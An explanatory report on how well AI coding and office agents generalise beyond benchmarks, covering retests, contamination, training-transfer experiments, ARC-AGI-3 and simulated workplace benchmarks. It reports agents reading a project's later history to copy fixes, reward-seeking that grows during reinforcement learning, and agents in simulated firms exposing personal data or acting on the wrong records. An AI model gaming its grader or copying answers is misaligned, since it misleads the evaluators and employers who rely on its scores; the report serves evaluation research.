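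A startup's private product may also be messier or less well documented than a popular open-source project, so the 10-point difference could reflect distribution shift as well as models being unable to rely on memorised code. The 858 held-back tasks would help to separate the two effects, because they come from the same kind of project as the public tasks, but Scale keeps those results off its public leaderboards.

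Some of the larger reported drops are misleading. Morph compares GPT-5's 14.9% on the startup tasks with its 41.8% on the public ones, a drop of 27 points. But when Scale Labs first compared the two sets in 2025, GPT-5 scored 23.1% on the public tasks, so the drop was 8 points. The 41.8% comes from a later run, and Scale has allowed some runs 250 steps and others only 50. Most of the 27-point drop therefore probably comes from a change in test conditions.

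The scores over time are more encouraging for the developers. Between the 2025 comparison and September 2026, the best score rose from 23.3% to 61.5% on the public tasks and from 17.8% to 51.5% on the private startup tasks. Scale also changed its scaffold during that period, which accounts for some of both increases. Even so, a gain of 34 points on private code is hard to explain if developers had only trained their models to do well on public tests, as Sutskever suspected. Each company's newer model also lost a smaller share of its public score on private code. GPT-5 lost over a third and GPT-5.4 just over a quarter, while Claude Opus 4.1 lost about a fifth and Opus 4.6 about a tenth. The margins of error are wide, so this trend is tentative.

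### Memorised answers and faulty questions

A retest measures generalisation only if both sets of questions are sound and the models have no access to the answers. Recent audits found problems with both conditions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined an older benchmark of 500 programming tasks, also from open-source projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Given only the identification number of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.

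This proves that the models had seen some of the answers, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. A rough calculation gives some idea. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of its models often failed, and judged that 59.4% of them, or about 82, had faults that made them extremely difficult or impossible. One required a specific function name that was not in the description. By September 2026, Morph listed Claude Fable 5 at 95.0%, a score reported by its developer, Anthropic. Unless Anthropic had repaired the tests, Fable 5 must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks, even if it solved all 418 others. Memorised answers are a likely reason, though a capable model can also guess some unstated requirements from a project's conventions.

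OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its audit had found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. This suggests that memorised answers account for little of the drop between public and startup tasks, although training on a project's code can help a model even if it can't reproduce that code.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. A review by AI investigators, with a researcher making the final judgement, rejected 27.4% of the public tasks, and a separate group of software engineers rejected 34.1%. In one task, the description showed a line of text starting with one space, but the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed. Other tests checked too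 little and accepted incomplete work. Scale released a validated public set of 642 tasks that September, according to Morph.

Faulty tasks can distort a retest in either direction. OpenAI audited only the public set, so the startup tasks might contain more faults or fewer. If one in six of the startup tasks that Muse Spark 1.1 could otherwise solve had an impossible test, that alone would produce its 10-point drop. If the public tasks have more such faults, the true drop is larger than 10 points. The task descriptions can also make agents look better than they would at work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows that some descriptions include details of the original solution that no test checks. An ordinary bug report would rarely include such details.

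Some agents could also look up the answers during the test. The scaffold that Scale used for its four comparable models let the agent read each project's full history, including the later fix. A user reported in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had exploited this in 21 of 100 tasks, according to Morph. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report within a week, but Scale has not said which version it used. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions in this way. New questions do not prevent this kind of cheating if the agent can still read the answers in the project files.

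Tests outside programming also have many faults. In 2025, the research company FutureHouse checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* describes that audit and reports that the exam's makers later found an 18% error rate in their own check. It also quotes an estimate that OSWorld, a test of computer use, understated performance on its web-browser tasks by 28%, because websites had changed and the scoring software no longer recognised correct results.

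In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI started an auditing programme, Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026) presents in *The Epoch Brief* as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Reviewers can mark a benchmark as verified, flawed or lacking enough information to judge. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* as flawed, although 93 software developers helped select its tasks and Epoch AI had earlier put its error rate at only 5% to 10%. In its own runs of the benchmark, Epoch AI deletes the later project history and blocks internet access, which closes the loophole in the other scaffold.

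### Why scores rise together

Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely related, though they should be only weakly related if models learned just the tests that developers aimed at. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that whichever of two models scores higher on one benchmark also scores higher on the other about three times in four.

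This agreement lets Epoch AI combine results from 41 benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which resembles a method that educational testers developed to compare students who took different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and together they give the model's expected score:

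expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. In an example from Epoch AI, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

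Software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the range of values that best fits the known scores. Not every model needs to have taken every test, because the software can compare models that took different tests through models that took several. A model enters the index only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since scores near the extremes provide little information. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

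The index is good evidence that progress is broad, because memorising the answers to one benchmark would raise only that score. It is weaker evidence that skills transfer, because a developer who trained separately for every popular kind of test would produce the same pattern. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index overestimates some models because developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and it sees some evidence that makers of downloadable models do this more aggressively. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, arguing that a tendency to score highly across benchmarks is a distorted picture of general capability.

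Correlations also look stronger when a comparison spans several years because, as Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out, models released years apart differ on almost any task. A firm usually chooses between models released within a few months of each other, and their order on one test predicts their order on another less reliably. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies a second, smaller pattern within the index that remains after removing general capability, and names it after Anthropic's Claude models.

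For work that no benchmark covers, the main limitation is that a correlation shows how models rank, not how well they perform. If every model scored a quarter as much on a firm's tasks as on a public test, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with 80% on the test would get 20% at the firm. The index also does not sample work at random. It uses tests that somebody thought worth building and could score between 0 and 1. Some tasks that people find trivial are hard for AI, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, another LessWrong post, shows that these tasks do not fit on a single scale of difficulty. The hundred small judgements in Patel's working day may well be tasks like these.

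A firm can still use the method if it first tests several models on its own cases. Suppose it estimates from the results that those cases have a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 would score about 26%, and one with 160 about 74%. The firm might then do better to wait for the next model than to adapt the current one. If the scores do not rise with the capability index, waiting for a better general model is unlikely to help.

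### How much new questions can explain

Models scored about 10 points lower on average on the startup tasks, with individual drops from 5 to 16. This is the best current estimate of how much unfamiliar questions lower a leading coding agent's score, though some of the drop comes from different codebases and perhaps from faulty tests. If the gap at a firm were 45 points, as in the invoice example, a 10-point drop would explain less than a quarter of it. SWE-Bench Pro does not measure daily use, so it cannot give the actual share for any of these models.

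A change of scaffold can matter as much as new questions. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-Bench Pro with OpenAI's own scaffold, but the same model scored 41.0% with Scale's, according to Morph. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also finds that scaffolds have a very large effect on tests of agents, especially for weaker models. A firm that builds a poor scaffold could therefore see a larger drop in performance than unfamiliar code would cause, even if the model generalises well.

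Retests also keep the original scoring rule, so they miss whatever that rule overlooks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would reject many of the patches that pass such tests. The startup tasks still come with a clear description, a working codebase and automatic tests, which a firm's own work often lacks. An agent whose score drops 10 points on a retest could therefore generalise much less well than that drop suggests, if the skills that do not carry over are the ones it needs when nobody has prepared the task.

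## Training experiments: whether skills learned in one environment transfer

Training experiments change the model, whereas retests change only the questions. A researcher trains a model in one environment, tests it before and after on tasks from outside that environment, and attributes any difference in performance to the training. If skills learned in a simulated shop also help with spreadsheets and servers, developers have a way to prepare models for firms they have never seen. If not, Patel's objection stands, and someone has to build a separate environment for each laboratory's slides.

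### How an agent learns from its attempts

Consider an agent that answers customers' questions for a simulated seller of computer parts. The environment gives it a request, such as whether a set of parts will work together, and a database to search. The agent attempts the task several times, and its attempts differ because chance plays a part in its choices. A grader then scores each attempt against a checklist:

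score = criteria met / criteria on the checklist

Suppose the checklist has four criteria and four attempts meet 1, 2, 2 and 3 of them. Their scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, which average 0.5. The training software makes the choices in the last attempt more likely and those in the first less likely. It ignores the middle two because their scores equal the average. Then it moves on to the next task with the adjusted model. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

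The adjustment covers everything the agent did in an attempt. If the best attempt checked the power supply and also opened with a cheerful greeting, both become more likely. Over thousands of tasks the greeting's effect cancels out, because bad attempts include it about as often, but a habit that goes with success throughout the environment keeps being reinforced. If every simulated customer has only one open order, an agent that always picks the most recent order will always be right, and training will reinforce that habit as strongly as reading the customer's message. At a real shop, where customers have several orders open, the same agent will sometimes refund the wrong one. The network that learned the positions of stars and moons instead of their shapes made the same kind of mistake.

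### The CoreCraft experiment

*EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, from February 2026, is the fullest published test of whether such training carries over to other work. Its environment, CoreCraft, simulates the customer support desk of an invented online retailer. It holds more than 2,500 records of 14 types, including orders, warranties and stock levels, and the agent has 23 tools for searching and changing them. The designers added flaws typical of real company data, such as conflicting timestamps and incomplete records.

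Some of that mess is meant to make easy habits fail. The search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when it has left some out. When asked for all of November's orders for one product, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. An agent trained on a tool that always returned everything would have had no reason to learn to check for missing results.

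The researchers trained GLM 4.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights and 357 billion parameters. The model went through 1,000 training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each. Another AI model graded the final answers against checklists written by human experts. The researchers tested the model on 150 other tasks, chosen at random and kept out of training, and counted an answer as a pass only if it met every criterion.

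They also ran four tests from outside CoreCraft. Two come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls software functions correctly, one at a time or several at once. τ²-Bench Retail simulates conversations with a shop's customers. Toolathlon has 108 long tasks, such as marking coursework or managing servers, across 32 applications.

| Test | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
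|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | 25.37% | 36.76% | 11.39 |
| Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | 6.8 |
| τ²-Bench Retail | 68.7% | 76.1% | 7.4 |
| BFCL, several calls at once | 91.0% | 95.5% | 4.5 |
| BFCL, single calls | 91.5% | 93.5% | 2.0 |

The gain on the held-out tasks moved GLM 4.6 ahead of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 33.49%, and level with GPT-5.1. The gain is probably not due to chance. If the two GLM 4.6 scores came from separate sets of 150 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about 5.3 points, and the gain is just over twice that. Both scores came from the same tasks, which should make the comparison more precise.

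However, the held-out tasks come from the same invented company, with the same tools and policies, so they test whether the model can handle new requests in a familiar environment. The outside tests are better evidence about unfamiliar environments, and Toolathlon is the best of them because it has the least in common with a parts shop. The model gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, about 60% of its gain on the held-out tasks. It also became more reliable, solving 19 of the 108 Toolathlon tasks on all three runs, compared with 10 before training. But training removed a smaller share of failures as the tasks became harder and less similar: half on simultaneous function calls, about a quarter on τ²-Bench Retail and only 8% on Toolathlon.

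The skills that transferred may have been fairly simple. After training, the model averaged 33.2 turns per Toolathlon task, up from 27.9, which the researchers interpret as more thorough exploration. They also report that it ordered steps better and handled dates more strictly. For instance, the trained model restricted a search to orders placed within 30 days after a support ticket, while the untrained one compared the dates inconsistently. A new employee would need these skills at any firm, but they are very different from knowledge of how a particular firm works.

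The experiment does not establish that realism caused the gains. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* credits its varied tasks, expert checklists and lifelike workflows, but it doesn't include a comparison with a second copy of the model trained in a cruder environment. Any 1,000 tasks that involved tools might have produced similar gains. The researchers list that comparison as future work, along with longer training and tests on other models. All of them work for Surge AI, which sells training environments and so benefits if customers believe that expensive, realistic ones are worth the money. Their affiliation is no reason to doubt the scores, but the missing comparison would be more convincing if an independent group ran it.

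### Learning by copying and learning by trial

Controlled studies have isolated a different factor, the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the alternative to reinforcement learning, a developer trains the model to reproduce worked examples.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on the same model and tasks, then changed the rules for the test. In a street navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, but the test required left and right instead. The model's accuracy under the changed rule was 80.8% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%, while supervised training lowered it to 1.3%. In a card game, the picture cards counted as 10 during training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 15.0%, while supervised training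 lowered it to 3.4%.

The card game result calls for caution, because a model that scores 15% has hardly mastered the new rule. Chu and colleagues also found that some supervised training beforehand was still useful, because it made the model's answers consistent enough for reinforcement learning to work. Their model had 11 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* cites a similar result for software tools from Qian and colleagues' *ToolRL* (2025), in which models trained with reinforcement learning coped with unfamiliar tools that supervised models struggled to use.

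Transfer from mathematics to other subjects is a harder test, because the training and test subjects differ completely. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 downloadable models that developers had tuned for reasoning. Most of those that had become good at mathematics did not carry the gains over to other areas. Since those models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also did well in other subjects, while those trained with supervised learning often lost general abilities.

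The same material can therefore make a model broader or narrower, depending on the training method. This goes against the simplest reading of Sutskever's suspicion, that reinforcement learning itself makes models narrow. These studies don't address his worry about which environments developers choose, because they compared methods on tasks the researchers had already picked.

### What developers pay to have simulated

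The choice of environments depends largely on what people can build and score at a reasonable price. In early 2026, *Gradient Updates*, an Epoch AI newsletter, published Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people from AI developers and environment startups. Half answered in writing, and many sell environments, but they tended to agree on prices.

A copy of a simple website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack can cost about $300,000. Each task usually costs between $200 and $2,000 to write, so a set of 1,000 tasks like CoreCraft's would cost between $200,000 and $2 million before any training. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimated that developers then spend around $2,400 per task on computing, so a badly written task wastes more money on computing than it cost to write.

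Large developers can afford training environments. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year, which is small compared with the about $19 billion OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Developers can spread the cost of an Excel environment over millions of users, but a simulation of one laboratory's habits has only one customer, and a laboratory that wants help with its slides cannot afford to fund one. These costs support Patel's argument that training models separately for each local task would be uneconomic, and they make transfer more valuable.

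Mathematics and programming tasks came first because their answers are easy to check. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create, but that training on them doesn't transfer as well to other abilities. This is one founder's impression, and the Qwen3-14B experiment suggests that transfer depends on the training method. Demand has since moved towards office work, such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and building pivot tables. Another founder said that developers look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable, and called office workflows "perfect for that".

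The second condition excludes a lot of work. In programming, automatic tests can confirm that code runs, but some solutions that pass are much better designed than others. Graders also have to withstand cheating, which the interviewees named as their main concern about quality. A model may find the answer online or look through a project's later history, as some agents did on SWE-Bench Pro. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to close such loopholes. Cheap copies of websites are also often full of bugs, and an agent may learn to work around faults that the real site doesn't have.

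Task difficulty also matters. The model learns from differences between its attempts, so if all of them fail or all succeed, it has nothing to learn from. Several interviewees wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time before they would use a task. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 28% in 16 attempts and 73% in 64. CoreCraft's checklists reduce this problem by giving partial credit, so two failed attempts can still have different scores. Partial credit requires an expert to break good work into separate facts, which is easier for a refund than for a negotiation.

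Where no reliable grader exists, developers can instead use supervised training with a few good examples, a trade-off one interviewee described. If the findings of Chu and colleagues hold for large models, the work that is hardest to score will tend to get the kind of training that transfers least. A firm that mostly makes judgement calls might then benefit less from each new model than one that processes claims, even if the developer is equally unfamiliar with both.

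### When the general strategy is to please the grader

Training on a wider range of environments, one of Patel's two remedies, should make local tricks less useful. But the strategies that replace them may not be the ones an employer would want. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues there and at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

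An invented example with much simpler mathematics than theirs shows why. Suppose a model can succeed through a local trick or through a general strategy that works in every environment, and that it starts out using the trick 100 times as often. Suppose also that the model's tendency to use an approach doubles with every 100 tasks on which that approach works. After 1,000 tasks in one environment, both tendencies have doubled ten times, so the trick is still 100 times as common. If the 1,000 tasks are instead spread evenly over ten environments, each with its own trick, each trick works on only 100 tasks and doubles once, to 200 times the general strategy's starting level. The general strategy works on all 1,000 tasks and doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its starting level, which makes it about five times as common as any one trick.

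The arithmetic is the same whether the general strategy is to read the instructions carefully or to guess what the checklist contains. *Physics of RL*, a LessWrong post that used an earlier toy model, found that reward-seeking could win even when it was very rare at the start, if training was varied enough. The variety needed rose roughly as a power of how rare reward-seeking was at the start.

There is some evidence that this happens in practice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a single training run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. This confirms that reward-seeking grew during that run, but it doesn't show that variety was the cause, because the later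 versions had also had more training. Released models may behave differently, since developers add safety training before release.

Reward-seeking, rather than transferable skill, could explain some or all of the CoreCraft result. All four outside tests have graders, so a model that had become better at guessing what graders look for might improve on all of them. The researchers report that the trained model's emails about deliveries reliably included the order reference, the carrier, the expected date, the next steps and a contact address. This improvement fits either explanation, because a checklist would reward those details and most customers would appreciate them. The difference would show only in work that nobody checks. For example, an agent that processes invoices might fill in every field that the approval software validates but guess the cost code, which nobody looks at until the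 end of the year. To detect this, a firm would have to audit parts of the work that its usual checks leave out.

### Unfamiliar games with a human baseline

Sutskever's broader claim was that models generalise dramatically worse than people. ARC-AGI-3, a set of small, abstract video games that the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, puts both in the same unfamiliar situations. According to Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, an agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal. It has to work out by experiment what its actions do and what counts as winning, then apply what it has learned to harder levels. ARC Prize keeps some of the games hidden so that models can't memorise them.

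The score compares the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who are seeing the game for the first time. An agent gets 100% if it completes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline. At the launch, ARC Prize (2026) put humans at 100% and the best AI at 0.26%, which looked like strong support for Sutskever. Nine months later the scores were very different:

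| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The July score comes from Zeng and colleagues, the September ones from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The two columns differ in what the model retains. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long.

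Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the near-perfect result to the adapter, and other results partly support this. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with both memory functions switched on in July, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. But tripling Sol's score would raise it only to about 23% on the hidden games, and from 13.3% to 40% on the public ones. Astra's 99.9% therefore needed a better model as well as a better memory.

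A more elaborate harness helped the older models even more. Zeng and colleagues had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95% on the public games. The team could see those games while building the harness, and it reran games where the model scored poorly and kept the better score, so 95% probably overestimates how well the model would do on hidden games. Still, the model already had the abilities that the method required and lacked only the method. By September, Astra was doing something similar on its own. ARC Prize observed it turning game mechanics into logical rules and inventing a shorthand to track the state of play.

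Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The phrase "dramatically worse than people" no longer describes how quickly a leading model can learn a small new environment.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure how much practice a learner needs beforehand, which was also part of Sutskever's comparison. Keeping some games hidden stops a model from memorising them, but developers have had the public ones since March and could train on thousands of similar puzzles. A model trained this way would resemble Sutskever's student with 10,000 hours of practice. The human testers may have played many video games, but surely not on that scale. The score also counts actions but not thinking, and Astra's run with the adapter cost about $19,000.

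Whether a skill extends to a firm's own work matters more to the firm than how much practice the developer paid for. The games are harder than office work in some ways, since they don't state the goal and an employer does. They are much easier in other ways, because every move changes the grid at once, a new level confirms that the last one is complete, and an agent can try things out without harming anyone. By contrast, if an assistant mislabels a macrophage, the error may go unnoticed until a biologist happens to look at the slide again.

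The December scores also show how easily an evaluator can mistake lost memory for poor generalisation. Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 points below the human baseline with the standard harness and 2.5 points below it with its provider's adapter.

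## Simulated workplaces: how agents perform on enterprise workflows

Each step of an office task may be simple, but the worker has to follow company rules, stay within their access rights, cope with incomplete records and guess what vague requests mean. The steps also depend on one another, so a wrong customer number at the start causes errors in every later step. Ordinary benchmarks don't test most of these difficulties.

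Some researchers have built simulated workplaces, in which an agent works on a copy of a firm's software and databases and a grader inspects the results. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* reports that in the simulated retailer used for its training experiment, models that did well on ordinary benchmarks issued wrong refunds, repeated the same tool call endlessly and exposed customers' personal data.

### One task from request to score

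*EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) simulates a company with 164 database tables and 512 tools. Most of the team works at ServiceNow, which sells software for managing company workflows. The benchmark's 1,150 tasks cover customer service, human resources (HR), IT support, email, calendars, team chat, file storage and combinations of these. The experts who wrote the tasks needed nine steps on average to complete one, and up to 34. Thirty of the tasks are impossible and test whether agents refuse them.

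In one IT support task, an employee called Kenji Tanaka has fixed a failed network connection, recorded as incident INC0000004. The agent has to draft a help article about the fix and link it to the incident. Company rules require new articles to start as drafts and forbid the agent from accepting a tool's default settings without checking them. But two incidents share that number, because the database covers two organisations. A search by number returns the wrong one, which is still open and belongs to somebody else.

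The expert solution takes six tool calls. It looks up Tanaka's user number and searches for the incident, but the details don't match. It searches again for a resolved incident assigned to Tanaka, checks that no article is linked to it yet, creates the draft and links it to the incident.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first search result and linked the article to the other organisation's incident. It also left the article on the tool's default setting, "published". It failed both database checks used to score the work, one on the article's status and the other on the link. At a real firm this would have been worse than doing nothing, because somebody would have to find the article and withdraw it.

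A task counts as a success only if it passes every check, and the average task has about five, so an agent can do most of the work and still score zero.

### Scores since the release

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best of 14 models was Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 37.4% of tasks. It completed 51.9% of email tasks but only 23.8% of IT support tasks. Each agent received only the tools its task required, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no worse when the researchers added up to 15 irrelevant ones. On the impossible tasks, the best model refused without causing side effects only 53.9% of the time.

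Newer models do better, but the top score barely changed between July and early December. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reports a rerun of 1,117 of the tasks with a different scaffold. Claude Fable 5 led in July with 51%. It passed 79% of the individual checks, but a task counts as passed only if all its checks pass. In early December it still led the live leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark*, with 51.1%, ahead of Gemini 3.7 Flash with 50.4%. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra was outside the top three. Over the same months, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose roughly tenfold.

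The stalled score may mean that general progress does little for this kind of work. It may also mean that some checks accept only one of several reasonable answers. In one customer service task, the agent must link a help article to a case, but the only relevant article is retired. The expert solution is to republish it, because the rules allow links only to published articles. A cautious employee would first ask why a colleague had retired it, but the customer service rules tell the agent not to ask for confirmation.

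The designers ran draft tasks through GPT-5, Gemini and Claude and discarded the easy ones, so the 51% is not a typical success rate for office work either. Claude Fable 5 scored 95% on SWE-bench Verified, and the 44-point difference reflects both this selection and the differences between office work and coding.

### What a plan is worth

Malay and colleagues also tested what would happen if somebody else did the planning. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 plans from different sources in the three hardest single areas:

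| Source of the plan | Customer service | IT support | HR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| The same model, before starting | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| The same model, with a new agent for each part | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| A human expert | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

The human plans raised three weaker models' scores by 14 to 35 points. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 3.8% to 37.2% in customer service, a higher score than Claude Opus 4.5 achieved there without a plan.

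Malay and colleagues conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. But the people who wrote the human plans had already solved the tasks, and their plans also explained which rules applied and why the order of steps mattered. A plan for Tanaka's request would presumably say which of the two incidents was his. Part of the gain from these plans therefore comes from having someone else read the rules and resolve the ambiguities. Even with an expert's plan, two-thirds of the IT support tasks failed.

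Claude scored 5 to 11 points higher when it first wrote itself a plan. The plan added no outside information, so the model already had some of the ability it seemed to lack.

### An insurer with its own rules

*Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, February 2026) gives a better view of local knowledge. The researchers worked with chartered underwriters, who decide whether to insure an applicant and on what terms, to invent an insurer with its own guidelines. The agent answers questions from one of the insurer's staff.

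A typical hard question is whether an applicant counts as a small business. The size limits depend on industry codes from 2012, but the agent's main table uses codes from 2022, so the agent has to convert between them using two other tables. It also has to find out whether the industry's limit is based on staff or revenue, and ask the underwriter for the applicant's figure. Another model, GPT-4.1, plays the underwriter and reveals at most two facts at a time.

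On 300 such tasks, 13 models from 2025 scored between 30% and about 90%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with 90.3% in the results table and 88.3% in the paper's text. But it completed only 30.9% of tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, which also simulates office work with company rules, so a firm should be wary of any single figure for how well agents do such work.

Dsouza and colleagues then looked at whether models did worse where the insurer departed from common practice. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, without giving them the company's documents, to rate how surprising each correct answer was. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, got almost all of the least surprising tasks right but only 66% of the most surprising ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. When GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano recommended products, 58% to 66% of the time they named ordinary insurance products that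 other companies sell but this insurer doesn't.

All the models could consult the guidelines, but the smaller ones often relied on what insurers usually do, which fails when a firm does something unusual. This is the clearest generalisation failure in these tests, and it was much smaller in the stronger model. The comparison is imperfect because surprising answers may also require more steps, and because Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to rate the tasks on which it was scored.

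### Real requests and the effect of the scaffold

Both of those companies are invented. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses requests that employees of an AI start-up made to an agent between March and May 2026. The requests included reconciling accounts, drafting daily reports and building web pages. The researchers made 852 repeatable tasks from 5,291 recorded requests.

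The scores rate quality from 0 to 1, so they aren't success rates. Fixed rules check that the right kind of file exists and opens, and a model grades the content for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness. On 120 tasks that people had audited, GPT-5.5 in the Codex scaffold scored highest, at 0.663. Marketing and finance tasks scored lower than most, which Zhong and colleagues partly attribute to company-specific conventions that seldom appear in public data.

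The choice of scaffold made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three scaffolds but 0.458 in a fourth, Hermes. Records of its attempts suggest that Hermes interfered with the way Claude models tend to explore, which is by running scripts and fixing what goes wrong. Hermes often held these actions for approval, or cut off a long record before the agent had produced its file. On the full set of 852 tasks, in one shared scaffold, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by only 0.017. For a firm choosing between these two models, badly designed approval steps could therefore do more harm than picking the lower-scoring model.

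Scores on other tests also depend on the scaffold. The software vendor Atomicwork reports in *ITSMBench* that changing the scaffold changed Claude Opus's score by seven points. Progress on EnterpriseOps-Gym is also harder to judge because the 37.4% and the 51% come from different scaffolds. On ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench*, a separate leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 is first at 37.4% and GPT-5.4 is second at 34.8%.

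Zhong and colleagues also ran a small test of learning from experience. A model wrote instructions based on an agent's attempts at ten web-page tasks, and the agent then used them on five new tasks of the same type. Instructions by GPT-5.5 raised scores by 0.07 on average, while those by Claude Haiku 4.5 lowered them by 0.09. Five tasks are very few, so this is only a hint that poor instructions can make an agent perform worse.

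### Succeeding every time

A firm that handles the same kind of request every day needs an agent that gets it right each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain only successes:

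pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With nine successes in ten attempts, the estimate for eight in a row is 9/45, or 20%.

If an agent has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row on the same task (pass^8) is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 80%. The second agent is much easier to deploy, because the firm can learn which tasks not to give it.

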